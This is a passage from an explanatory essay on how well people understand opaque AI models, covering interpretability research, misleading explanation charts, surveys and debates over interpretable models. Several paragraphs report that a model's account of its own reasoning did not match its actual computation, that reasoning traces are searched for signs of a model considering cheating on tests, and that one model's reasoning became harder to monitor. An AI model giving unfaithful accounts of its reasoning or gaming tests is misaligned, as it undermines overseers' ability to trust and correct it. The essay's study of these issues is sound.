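Part of the trouble is arithmetic. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 1% of users' requests. The chance that a designer sees at least one harmful answer in n independent tries is

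1 − 0.99ⁿ

If 1% of a model's answers are harmful, a designer who tries it 20 times, the number of articles in Liao's study, has about an 18% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer. She would need about 300 tries for a 95% chance. If the product answers 100,000 requests a day, about 1,000 of the answers will be harmful.

Even 300 tries help only if they resemble what users will type. A designer who knows what the product is for tends to write clear requests about things it should handle, while users misspell words, leave out facts and ask about other things. The more experienced designers in Liao's study deliberately looked at unusual cases as well as typical ones. Three of the less experienced designers each picked a single example and designed around it.

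It is especially tempting to rely on a single example with a language model, because people tend to generalise from one good answer, as in Vafa's experiments. A designer who sees a chatbot plan a week of vegetarian meals might assume it can also add up the protein in them.

A chatbot's description of what it can do may be wrong, like any of its other outputs, so designers still need to test it. The provider can also change the model, so a designer who has found 300 useful test prompts should keep them and run them again after each update.

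### Explanation as practice

Musicians face a related problem with AI models that generate sound. *Explainable AI through the Lens of Material Agency* (Zheng, Xambó Sedó and Bryan-Kinns, July 2026) proposes "material explainability", meaning activities and resources that turn a model into something artists and designers can work with. Such an explanation would be a tool, tutorial or worked example that helps someone learn by doing, rather than a statement about why the model produced a certain output.

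Their own example uses autoencoders, which consist of two connected networks. The first compresses a sound into a short list of numbers, and the second turns such a list back into sound. The set of possible lists is called the latent space. A musician could change the numbers directly, but few of them correspond to familiar qualities like pitch or loudness, so sliders for them would be hard to label.

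The researchers' toolkit, Latent Terrain, links the latent space to a flat surface instead. If the second network needs eight numbers, each point on a tablet stands for one set of eight. The musician moves a stylus, hears the sound change and gradually learns where different sounds are. She may become good at finding the sounds she wants without being able to say what any of the eight numbers means.

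Four artists used the toolkit for projects that included a live performance system and a virtual gallery of sounds from Beijing's old courtyard neighbourhoods. Jiatong Liu, who made the gallery, said she had to learn through trial and error to deal with unpredictability without getting rid of it. Another artist found the models less intuitive than ordinary synthesisers and complained that he often had to build his own tools. Zheng and colleagues recommend letting artists fit models into their existing ways of working, helping them learn by making things, and giving them places to share techniques.

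The chapter is still under review, and its authors built the toolkit they discuss. The four artists already shared an interest in this kind of sound, and their comments don't show how well they could predict what a model would do. In earlier workshops, the team had musicians use the stylus to recreate pieces of sound. Measuring how closely the musicians matched the originals before and after practice would test whether working with the material had taught them to control it.

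The approach may also suit music better than most products. A musician can keep an unexpected sound if she likes it, and she has weeks to learn the instrument. Someone using a food diary expects the right answer the first time, so the designer has to practise with the model beforehand.

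## How much developers understand of the models they train

In 2023 an interviewer on the American television programme *60 Minutes* asked Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, how people could fail to know exactly how a system works when people had designed it. Hinton replied that they had designed only the learning algorithm, which he compared to designing the principle of evolution. He said that when this algorithm interacts with data, it produces complicated networks that are good at doing things, but that people don't really understand exactly how the networks do them.

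Researchers have since begun to trace some of the computations inside such networks. But few developers do this work, and studies suggest that those who don't can misread even the charts meant to help them understand models.

### What developers can look up

The developers of a language model can inspect and alter it in ways that neuroscientists mostly cannot with a brain. They know its architecture (its layers and how they connect), its training procedure and every weight. They can also stop the model halfway through a calculation, change one number and run it again from the same point.

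The training data are a partial exception. A company may hold every document it used, but nobody has read them all. Reading ten trillion words at 250 words a minute, without stopping, would take about 76,000 years. A developer can search the collection for a particular sentence, but has only a rough idea of what else is in it.

As with Pomerleau's network, this access doesn't give developers an understanding of how the model works. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, from the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares the problem to explaining a car's differential, the mechanism that lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds. Someone who asks how a differential works wants an explanation in terms of its gears rather than its atoms.

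The If Anyone Builds It site contrasts language models with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. According to the site, Deep Blue's engineers could have said exactly what each number in the program meant and predicted with some confidence what changing it would do. The developers of a language model can change any number and watch the result, but they usually can't predict it.

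### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Mechanistic interpretability is research that traces a trained network's behaviour to identifiable computations inside it. One obstacle is that a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for "features", patterns across many units that they hope will each stand for one thing.

A common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent a model's internal values as a mixture of a few features from a long list. Suppose two units output 0.6 and 0.8, and the list contains the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The mixture could be 0.6 of (1, 0) plus 0.8 of (0, 1), or 1 of (0.6, 0.8). Training favours mixtures with few features, so the autoencoder would use the single feature (0.6, 0.8). Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and name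 it.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used a related tool on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. Their tool imitates the calculations in the model's layers, using features instead of the original units. For a single prompt, it lets researchers estimate how much one active feature adds to another:

contribution = strength of the first feature × weight of the connection between them

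A feature with a strength of 2 and a connection weight of 0.5 adds 1 to the next feature. Researchers draw the largest contributions as arrows to make a map from the question to the answer. To check the map, they suppress one of its features in the original model and see whether the output changes as the map predicts.

When researchers asked the model for 36 + 59, the map showed two parallel paths. One added the numbers roughly and produced a result near 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. If "near 92" means 88 to 97, the only candidate ending in 5 is 95, which is the model's answer.

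No developer had written this method into the model. The developers had every weight beforehand, just as the bank's analyst had all six of hers, but they couldn't read these two paths at a glance the way she could read h2 in the loan network. The researchers also found that the model used the last-digit features in texts that don't look like sums, such as journal citations where it had to work out the year from the volume number. A developer who knows this can predict that damaging those features would spoil some citations as well as some sums, which the weights alone would not have suggested.

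### How much the tracing misses

Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts themselves, and most were short, so the figure doesn't measure how much of the model they understand. Even when the method succeeds, the map it produces covers only part of the computation, and Anthropic says that reading one takes a few hours for a prompt of a few dozen words.

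Other results from 2025 cast doubt on whether the features are natural parts of the model. Paulo and Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same data from different random starting points. In one experiment with Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, only about 30% of the features recurred from one run to another. We would expect most of a model's natural parts to appear in every run.

In March 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported disappointing results from a practical test of sparse autoencoders, which was to detect harmful requests. A linear probe, a simpler tool that computes a weighted sum of the model's raw internal values and is fitted to labelled examples, did better on unfamiliar kinds of request. The team decided to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

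These failures matter more for some uses than others. A probe works only if researchers already know what to look for and have labelled examples of it. Nobody would have built a probe for "adds the last digits separately" before suspecting that the model did so. An unreliable list of features may still help researchers form such hypotheses, as long as they then test them in the original model.

If Anyone Builds It describes a successful test of this kind. In 2024 people noticed that language models ranked 9.11 as bigger than 9.9. Transluce, an independent research lab, had collected the texts that most strongly activated each unit in a small Llama model, and had trained another AI to summarise them in English. When the Llama model compared the two numbers, some of the most active units were associated with the September 11 attacks, dates or Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does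 come after 9.9. The researchers suppressed those units and the model gave the right answer.

Yudkowsky, who saw the demonstration, writes that he applauded hard because he had never seen anyone debug a language model's reasoning so directly. He adds that the same fault in a five-line program would have been trivial to fix. The repair also addressed only the question being asked. The researchers had learned what some of the units were associated with, but not everything those units do, and suppressing units associated with dates might well harm the model's answers about dates.

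Horvitz and West warned in 2026 that understanding of AI systems is lagging behind their capabilities. A method that takes hours to analyze a model's work on one short sum would have to become much faster, or largely automatic, to keep up with models that work on a task all day.

### Asking the model how it did it

Developers cannot reliably learn how a model works by asking it. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The researchers found no sign that the model had used this method.

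The model had presumably learned to explain addition from people's written explanations and, separately, to do addition by getting answers right. Nothing in that process ensured that the two would agree. The same happened with the decimals, where models asked at the time why 9.11 was bigger produced an argument about numbers that didn't mention dates or the Bible.

A reasoning trace, which a model writes before its answer, gives developers more information than an explanation written afterwards, but it can still mislead readers. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) asked 80 people to identify which steps in a model's written reasoning had caused which others. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. All of them scored below 50%, and neither their background nor their experience predicted their scores. Answers that a substantial majority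 agreed on were right only 40% of the time.

Written reasoning can still be useful to developers. For example, they can search it for signs that a model considered cheating on a test, even if they don't know which step led to which. But this depends on the model continuing to write such things down in a recognisable form, and OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its newest model's written reasoning had become harder to monitor.

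Few AI researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI systems to explain their decisions reliably by 2028. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a survey that AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran in October 2023 among 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. One question was whether users of typical state-of-the-art systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choice, meaning that the AI correctly explains its internal decision-making in a way humans can understand. Of the 912 people who answered, only 20% gave this better than even odds. The median answer was "unlikely", defined as a 10 to 40% chance.

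People were more hopeful about 2043. The median respondent gave an even chance that at least some leading systems could by then be trusted to explain their actions accurately. But "at least some" is an easier standard than "typical", so the gap between the answers doesn't measure how much progress researchers expected in those 15 years.

Neither question was about what developers understand. Even if a model can't explain how it reached an answer, its developers might be able to trace it another way, as they did with 36 + 59. The responses also came before that work, so they don't show what researchers thought of it.

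AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. It describes its surveys as "very similar" to one another, so it may have repeated the question about true reasons. The Hungarian news site Portfolio doesn't mention that question in its account of the results, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), so it's unclear whether opinion has shifted.

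Portfolio reports that only about 10% of invited researchers responded to the survey. People at the leading AI companies, who have the best access to the largest models, are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts takes its names. Other researchers, quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, have complained that the survey's framing and its funders' interests lean towards alarm. That complaint applies more to the survey's questions on human extinction than to one about explanations.

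### Data scientists and a suspicious age

Most developers who want to know what a model is doing are more likely to load a standard package that draws charts than to trace the model's circuits. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) examined how well data scientists use two such packages. The researchers first watched 11 people at a large technology company work through a dataset and a model prepared for the study.

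The data came from the 1994 US census, and the models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Six participants had an interpretable model that reads a value from a separate curve for each feature and adds the values up. The other five had a model made of many decision trees, with charts from SHAP, the method whose output Chromik's non-experts saw as coloured cells.

The researchers had planted problems that data scientists meet at work. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average, as if somebody had filled in missing values carelessly. Suppose 25 people in a sample were really 38, and 8 of them, or 32%, were high earners. If another 24 high earners are now recorded as 38, the share rises to 32 out of 49, or 65%. A model trained on these records learns to associate being exactly 38 with a high income, and its chart shows a spike at that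 age.

| Problem | People who noticed it, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| The data were from 1994 and might be out of date | 10 |
| Twenty misclassified people were too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |
| Many high earners had the age 38 | 4 |
| The same information about education appeared in two columns | 3 |
| Working hours were sorted into arbitrary ranges | 3 |
| One employer appeared under three names | 1 |

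The researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing a problem. They also revealed the first problem by asking directly whether the model would work on current data. For the age problem, they asked only how age related to income, and most participants read the answer off the chart. One wrote that the reason for the spike was unclear but that "the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Participants nevertheless rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

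The duplicated column could also mislead people. If education raises a person's predicted chance of a high income by 20 percentage points, and the model splits this effect evenly between two columns, each column seems to add only 10. A data scientist who ranks the features by importance may then place education too low.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. Half saw the real charts. The others saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the features with the least influence on the model appeared to have the most. People who saw the false charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were just as confident in the explanations and rated the model as no less ready for use. About two-thirds of all respondents rated the model on the "ready" side of neutral.

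Some people came up with a story to explain the false charts. One wrote that being college-educated, married and white indicated a high income, "which makes actual sense". Others relied on the tool's reputation, including a participant in the first study who reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". Few people in the survey could accurately describe what the charts showed, although all had a tutorial.

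People using the interpretable model read their charts more accurately than those using SHAP and found the task less tiring. More experienced data scientists were less inclined to recommend a model based on nonsensical charts.

The study may understate how well developers know their own models. Its participants hadn't trained the models or collected the data, and those in the survey couldn't run their own checks. Someone who had spent a month on the dataset would have had more chances to wonder about the 38-year-olds. Participants also had nothing at stake beyond a small gift. But the models were far simpler than a language model, and people often inherit a colleague's model at work. The study is good evidence that training in machine learning doesn't stop people from taking a chart at face value.

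### Who will explain it to the voters

A developer can understand a model well and still be unable to explain it to the people it affects. To study this, Brandão, Carbonera and colleagues (2019) surveyed 15 machine-learning experts at an industrial research laboratory, then had five of them build a small model and talk about it for about 47 minutes each (*Mediation Challenges and Socio-Technical Gaps for Explainable Deep Learning Applications*).

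The five participants' task was to help build a backup for their country's electronic voting system. If the voting machines failed, people would write their candidates' numbers on paper, and the model would read the digits. All five participants knew the voting system as citizens, and they also knew the standard digit-reading exercise, which uses a collection of handwritten digits called MNIST.

In the first part of the interview, the experts could say whatever the task brought to mind. They talked about software and data, and mostly found the problem simple and familiar. One said that people had considered MNIST solved for a long time. None asked for other data, although they could have. The experts began to talk more about difficulty and the limits of what they knew only when the interviewers asked about the system's development and use.

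The later questions may have been harder because even an expert who knows every layer of the network has to think about ballots to see the problems. Suppose the model reads 99% of single digits correctly and a candidate's number has five digits. If the errors are independent, the chance of reading the whole number correctly is 0.99⁵, or about 95%, so the model would get about one vote in 20 wrong. MNIST's digits also come from American writers, and people in other countries may write a 1 or a 7 differently.

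When pressed, the experts said that in a real project they expected someone else to connect the technical work with the people using the system. Product designers are obvious candidates for that job, but many in Yang's and Liao's studies were waiting for a developer to tell them what the model could do.

Five people in one laboratory can't represent developers in general, and anyone who has done an MNIST exercise before is likely to give technical answers. Brandão and colleagues presented their conclusions to the five experts to check that they had understood them correctly. They had also chosen people who cared about practical uses. Of the 15 experts in their survey, 14 gave solving problems or finding applications as a reason for working in the field, so a lack of interest in the real world doesn't explain the results.

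### Black box, white box

Some people deny that there is much left to understand. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved" the black box problem, and it later repeated the claim to the UK Parliament. The firm was answering advocates of AI safety rules, who had cited the opacity of models as a reason for such rules. Yann LeCun, then the head of AI research at Meta, and the programmer John Carmack were among those who signed the statement.

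Neel Nanda, who runs the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known the claim was false. *If Anyone Builds It* reports that Martin Casado, a partner at the firm who had told the US Senate the same thing, later acknowledged that it wasn't true. Carmack said he hadn't proofread the statement, that it was clearly incorrect and that he didn't care much about the issue. Nothing published since supports the claim either. Two years later, a method that works on a quarter of selected prompts hasn't resolved the problem.

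Robin Hill, a lecturer in computer science at the University of Wyoming, says in a column for Communications of the ACM that we know exactly how deep learning works, and calls it "a complex data-gobbling number-crunching white box". She was answering Matt Welsh, who had written in the same magazine that nobody understands how large AI models work. Hill thinks they seem mysterious because people expect the wrong thing.

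Her example is a network that recognises dogs. People look inside it for a unit that stands for a wet nose or for fur, fail to find one, and conclude that the network is mysterious. She sees no reason why it should divide up dogs as we do. We may not even know how we do it ourselves, since we might be responding to a dog's gait when we think we are noticing its ears. She points out that past societies explained personality by blood, bile and phlegm, and that we would be astonished to find units for those in a network.

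Feature names can mislead, because a unit that responds to both "dates" and "Bible verses" may be tracking something we have no word for. Those labels are human categories, and in Transluce's case an AI wrote them as summaries of human texts.

People can understand a process that doesn't use their usual concepts. Schools don't teach addition by combining a rough total with a last digit, but the method takes only a few sentences to explain. Pomerleau wouldn't have chosen grass as a guide to steering, but he could name it once his tests exposed it. Hill's argument shows that we shouldn't expect a network's parts to match our own concepts, but not that there's nothing more to find out. Knowing "exactly how deep learning works" in her sense would not have explained why a model ranked 9.11 above 9.9.

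Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope also called AI systems white boxes in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, but for a different reason. They argued that developers can easily read and change everything inside these systems, which nobody can do with a human brain. Training uses this access to adjust the weights directly, so developers can shape a network's behaviour without first understanding how the network produces it.

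Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected in a reply that same year that being able to see the numbers isn't the same as being able to make sense of them. His point is sound, and "black box" blurs the same two things, as Henry objected after the quiz. Belrose and Pope's argument doesn't need the word, because what they say about access is true whatever we call it. (The Belrose who later found that sparse autoencoders disagree from one run to the next is the same person, and the two positions are compatible.)

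The people who build these systems mostly agree with Hinton about how well they are understood. Leo Gao, who did early work on sparse autoencoders at OpenAI, said in 2024 that it was "quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work". According to If Anyone Builds It, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all acknowledged this too. In his 2025 essay, Amodei gives the example of models that predict DNA and protein sequences well, but whose patterns are often hard for people to understand and so add little to biology. He also cites recent papers in which interpretability research helped people make sense of such patterns.

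Some of these people have reasons to stress how much is unknown. Bau Lab's *AI Action Plan RFI*, a submission to the US government, states that AI systems are currently black boxes, under a heading that calls interpretability the key to leadership in AI. Researchers who want support for a field will emphasise the problem it addresses, as investors who oppose regulation will play the problem down. This is a reason to look at the research results, and interpretability researchers have been frank about how often their methods fail.

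If Anyone Builds It guesses that interpretability is between one-fiftieth and one-five-thousandth as far along as it needs to be to tackle the big problems in AI. The upper figure is a hundred times the lower one, and the site gives no way to measure either.

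## Deciding whether the missing understanding matters

Banks, hospitals and courts have to decide what to do about opaque models long before interpretability researchers can explain them. They can replace such a model with one that people can understand, or keep it and rely on evidence of how well it performs. Scientists also want to learn about the world from their models, and may be able to without knowing how those models work inside.

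### Replacing the model

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* is the best-known case for replacing black box models. Cynthia Rudin first argues that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong in some cases if the black box is still needed, because an explanation that always matched the black box could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case in ten, and the person reading it can't tell whether hers is one of them.

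Even an explanation that predicts the model's output well can be false about how the model works. Suppose a program predicts from age and criminal record whether someone will be arrested again. In the data Rudin has worked with, both correlate with race. A second model could therefore reproduce many of the predictions with the rule "this person will be arrested because they are black", although the program never uses race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, the secret risk score that US courts use. It built a model of COMPAS's scores that depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. (A score can still disadvantage black defendants without using race, so her objection doesn't settle whether COMPAS is fair.)

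Her alternative is a list of rules that a program called CORELS learned from data. It predicts an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences

The list predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. A long questionnaire also gives clerks more chances to make a mistake. If they mistype 1% of entries, independently of one another, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain an error, compared with about 3% of forms with three.

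CORELS finds its list by making this sum as small as possible:

share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

The number λ sets how much accuracy the user will give up for a shorter list. Suppose λ is 0.01, and the best three-rule list gets 34% of cases wrong while the best ten-rule list gets 30% wrong. Adding 0.01 per rule to each error rate gives 0.37 and 0.40, so the program keeps the shorter list even though it makes more mistakes.

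The formula allows for a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity, but Rudin argues that in practice a simpler model often loses almost no accuracy. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the methods her team tried differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Because the team could interpret the results, they found and corrected faults in the data. This improved the predictions more than changing methods would have, and their most accurate models were simple ones.

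COMPAS offers only limited support for an argument about deep networks. Experts designed it by hand, and it seems to be opaque mainly because the company keeps it secret. The comparison suggests that courts could manage without a secret questionnaire, but not that a short list of rules would be enough to interpret a mammogram. Rudin replies that researchers can build some kinds of interpretability into image models too, and that she has not yet found a high-stakes problem that needs a complete black box.

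Babic and Cohen (2023), in *Algorithmic Explainability*, share her distrust of post-hoc explanations, which they call "fool's gold". But they think interpretable models will sometimes be less accurate, including in medicine, and that it is better to acknowledge this openly.

Rudin proposes requiring any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, which would help to settle such disputes case by case. Her stronger proposal is to forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Neither proposal would appeal to companies that charge for each prediction, since customers have little reason to keep paying for predictions they could make themselves from three rules.

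### Testing whether simpler models are easier to follow

Rudin's argument assumes that people can follow the models she recommends. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues tested this in *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022) with 168 people who worked in schools and 168 who worked in real estate. The school group saw models that predicted whether a student would fail. The real estate group saw models that predicted whether a house would sell for at least $645,000, a prediction that could help tax assessors decide which houses to inspect.

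Each participant worked with one interpretable model, either a decision tree or a linear formula, and one random forest, which combines many trees. For each model, they predicted its output for one student or house and then named the feature that mattered most overall. They did about equally well with both kinds of model but rated the interpretable ones as more confusing. Many who saw a decision tree picked the feature at the top or bottom of the diagram as the most important, although the instructions had identified which features mattered most.

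These results don't show that people understand a black box as well as a simple model. Everyone, including those given the random forest, saw a ranking of the model's most important features, so the black box was already partly explained. Participants answered only one question of each kind per model. With about 160 answers in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points.

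Bell and colleagues also compared the models' accuracy. The second-to-last column gives the share of the houses ranked highest by the model that were actually worth $645,000 or more, assuming that assessors can inspect a quarter of all houses.

| Model for house prices | Kind | Accuracy | Correct among top-ranked houses | Shown to participants? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Black box | 89% | 85% | No |
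| Random forest | Black box | 89% | 78% | Yes |
| Logistic regression | Interpretable | 88% | 75% | No |
| Linear regression | Interpretable | 87% | 74% | Yes |
| Decision tree | Interpretable | 86% | 78% | Yes |

The best black box beat the best interpretable model by about one point on overall accuracy, which supports Rudin. But on the measure that matters to an assessor with limited time, the best black box made seven more correct picks in every 100. For the student data, the best models of each kind tied on this measure.

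Bell and colleagues conclude that black-box models may be both the most accurate and the easiest to explain, but no participant saw XGBoost, the model with the seven-point advantage. The random forest they saw was no better at picking houses than the decision tree.

Bell and colleagues compare their black boxes to a television, which people can operate without knowing how it produces a picture. The comparison works for someone who only has to predict what a model will do. But a student who disputes a prediction needs someone to check whether it rests on a mistake, and an expert can check a small decision tree more easily than a whole forest of them, even if most teachers misread the tree's diagram.

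### When a simplified explanation is good enough

Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong also applies to much of science. Physics students use Newton's theory to learn why things fall, and they still understand something real even though the theory is less accurate than Einstein's. Scientists often simplify a model to make one pattern stand out. A post-hoc explanation could help people understand a system in the same way, by being false about details that don't matter to their question.

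LIME, one of the methods behind the bar charts in the speed-dating experiment, works roughly by making many slightly changed copies of one input and running the black box on each. It then fits a simple linear formula to the outputs, giving the most weight to copies close to the original.

For the loan applicant who earned 50,000 euros and owed 80,000, small changes to her figures would lead LIME to approximately

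score = 5·income − 4·debt

The formula gives the wrong score for many other customers. For someone who earns 100,000 and owes 50,000, it gives 3, but the network gives 1.5. The formula also leaves out the network's two hidden units. Yet it gets every customer's decision right, because both the formula and the network approve a loan exactly when debt is below 1.25 times income.

Rudin could reply that the bank should replace the network with the formula, and in this case she would be right. With a large network, though, a formula like this might hold only for people very similar to the applicant. The bank couldn't use it for everyone, but could still use it to tell the applicant correctly how much less debt would have got her the loan.

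How much an error matters depends on what the person wants to know. The applicant loses little if an explanation is slightly wrong about her score, but a judge who is wrongly told that a program predicted an arrest because the defendant is black is misled about what the judge most needs to know. Saliency maps can also fail by leaving out too much. Rudin shows two for the same photo of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look almost identical, so nobody could learn from them why the network preferred one label to the other.

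Whoever supplies an explanation can often check whether the reason given affected the decision. If a bank tells an applicant that debt was the reason for a refusal, it can lower the debt figure, leave everything else the same and see whether the decision changes.

### Relying on outside evidence

People trusted microscopes and medicines before anyone could explain them well. In 2019, the materials scientist Elizabeth Holm defended black boxes in *Science* on similar practical grounds. A black box may be worth using, she argued, when a wrong answer costs little compared with the value of a right one. If a right answer is worth V, a wrong one costs C and the model is right with probability p, using it pays on average when

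p × V > (1 − p) × C

A bad film recommendation does little harm, so even a poor model may be worth having. If a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as a right one does good, the model has to be right more than about 91% of the time to be worth using. Making this judgment doesn't require knowing how the model works, but someone has to measure how often it is right.

*Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* distinguishes between using a network to find a hypothesis and using it to justify one. A chemist who gets a list of promising compounds from a network can test each one in the laboratory. The network's opacity doesn't weaken those tests, but it would matter if the chemist skipped them and cited the network's output as proof.

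Doboszewski and Elder describe a search for asteroids in images from the Hubble space telescope. Over a year, 11,482 volunteers looked through images and found 1,488 asteroid trails. Researchers trained a network on the volunteers' answers and ran it on the whole archive. It marked 2,487 new trails, and the researchers confirmed 1,701 of them. They did not need to understand how the network worked to decide which trails to accept. But checking the marked trails could not reveal the ones the network had missed, so an astronomer would need another test to find out how many asteroids there are.

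### Filling the gaps in a picture of a black hole

The main example in Doboszewski and Elder's paper is harder, because astronomers can't look at a black hole and check. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio telescopes around the world, and in 2019 it produced the first image of a black hole's shadow. Its data are noisy and full of gaps, and many different images would fit them. Software has to fill the gaps using assumptions, such as that the picture is fairly smooth. The work is slow, and the image published in 2025 uses data from 2021. A neural network could speed it up, but if it filled a gap wrongly, astronomers might mistake the error for part of the black hole.

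The telescope's researchers already had this problem with their ordinary software, so they made images in several ways and compared them. Most images of the black hole at the centre of our galaxy showed a ring, which the researchers accepted. Bright spots on the ring appeared in different places depending on the method, so the researchers did not trust them.

Doboszewski and Elder propose four conditions for trusting an opaque method in this work:

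1. Its training data cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities.
2. Researchers keep track of the biases that their design choices may introduce.
3. Researchers first test it on something they have already studied by other means.
4. Its results agree with those of independent methods.

They think the first three are enough for watching black holes that astronomers have already imaged at a similar resolution. For anything new, such as sharper images than before, they also require the fourth.

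A cosmology study shows why the first condition matters. Researchers trained a model to estimate the amount of matter in a simulated universe from the properties of a single galaxy, and its estimates were accurate to within about 10%. But a model trained on one set of simulations failed on galaxies from another set. Excellent test results on the first set alone would not have revealed this problem.

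The fourth condition can easily seem to be met when it isn't. Suppose two methods each produce a false ring 10% of the time. If they are independent, both will do so in only 1% of cases, but if they share the assumption that causes the error, both could do so in as many as 10%. A program called PRIMO used machine learning to make a version of the 2019 black hole image that was about twice as sharp. It learned from about 30,000 simulated snapshots, which assumed a black hole mass that came partly from the earlier analysis of the same data. Agreement between the two images is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

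Doboszewski and Elder worry most about opacity in physics simulations, not neural networks. Astronomers use these simulations, which model hot gas around a black hole, to interpret their images. For the black hole at the center of our galaxy, they compared the simulations with 11 facts from observations, and no simulation matched them all. Six seemed to at first, but each failed at least one test when run for longer. The researchers can't tell whether the physics is incomplete, a measurement is wrong or the calculation is too coarse, even though people wrote every equation in the simulations. A neural network that learns from these simulations will also learn any errors in them.

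This case supports relying on outside evidence when it exists, but a bank may have less of it than an astronomer. The bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, only whether its borrowers do, so a model that wrongly refuses a whole group of reliable customers could look excellent in its records. Even if tests had firmly established that a model was 95% accurate, a refused applicant would not know whether she was one of the mistakes. Doboszewski and Elder accept that astronomy is an easier case because an error is unlikely to harm anyone, and that courts have good reasons to prefer interpretable models.

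### Learning about the world from an opaque model

A scientist may want a model to help them understand the world as well as make reliable predictions, but people can understand a model without understanding the world through it. The economist Thomas Schelling built a model of segregation so simple that he could run it with two kinds of coin on a checkerboard. A coin moves to the nearest free square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. After enough moves, the board becomes segregated, even though the rule doesn't move coins merely for being in a minority.

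The rule is easy to understand, but it doesn't tell anyone why a particular city is segregated, which might be because landlords or the state discriminate. Sullivan points out in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that the model could explain real cities only once researchers had evidence that people's preferences about their neighbours affect where they live. Some limited evidence appeared in the early 1990s. She calls the lack of such evidence "link uncertainty" and argues that it limits what scientists can learn from a neural network more than opacity does.

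To support this, she compares three networks that she considers equally opaque.

| What the network receives | What it predicts | Evidence linking the two |
|---|---|---|
| Photos of moles | Skin cancer | Strong, since doctors already judge moles partly by their appearance |
| Patients' medical records | 78 medical conditions | Mixed |
| Photos from dating websites | Sexual orientation | Weak for the biological theory that its makers wanted to support |

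The second network, Deep Patient, was trained on the records of about 700,000 people and predicted illnesses better than rival methods. One of its developers said, "we can build these models, but we don't know how they work." Deep Patient had unexpected trouble predicting uncomplicated diabetes. The developers suspected this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had a test reveals little about a patient. If so, the network was partly using doctors' decisions to order tests as a sign of illness. Researchers could still use it to find patterns worth investigating, but not to explain why a given patient fell ill.

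The third network, given five photos each of two men, one gay and one straight, identified the gay man 91% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. Its makers took this as support for a theory that prenatal hormones influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. But they noted that the network used cues such as grooming and the way people pose for dating profiles, which these hormones don't explain. It could therefore predict just as well if the theory were false.

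Sullivan's comparison shows that opacity alone can't account for the difference between the three cases, but it is less clear that opacity can be ignored. People had to learn something about what the network responded to before they could object that it was using grooming. Sullivan allows for this by limiting her claim to systems whose users know the outline of how they work and can roughly check which inputs matter. She accepts that a system known only by its inputs and outputs would usually teach its users little.

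The skin cancer network raises a similar difficulty, because most of what doctors understand about moles came before it. Sullivan says such a network might also discover new visual signs of cancer. For doctors to learn from that discovery, somebody would have to understand at least part of the model and work out what the sign was, as with Vedaldi's imagined mammogram network.

Better prediction doesn't have to reduce understanding, and Barnaby Crook and Lena Kästner deny that there is a general trade-off between the two. If a network predicts well, its input must contain useful information, and scientists may not have known that. Doboszewski and Elder report Helen Meskhidze's argument that cosmologists gain understanding when they use machine learning alongside simulations, because the simulations already include the physics that matters. The network then helps them explore a theory that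 they can explain without the network.

### What a refused applicant can demand

Reliable predictions may be enough for a bank, and evidence about the world may be enough for a scientist, but neither tells a customer why the bank turned them down. In 2018, Rudin complained that European data protection law seemed to require an explanation of some automated decisions without making clear whether the explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model.

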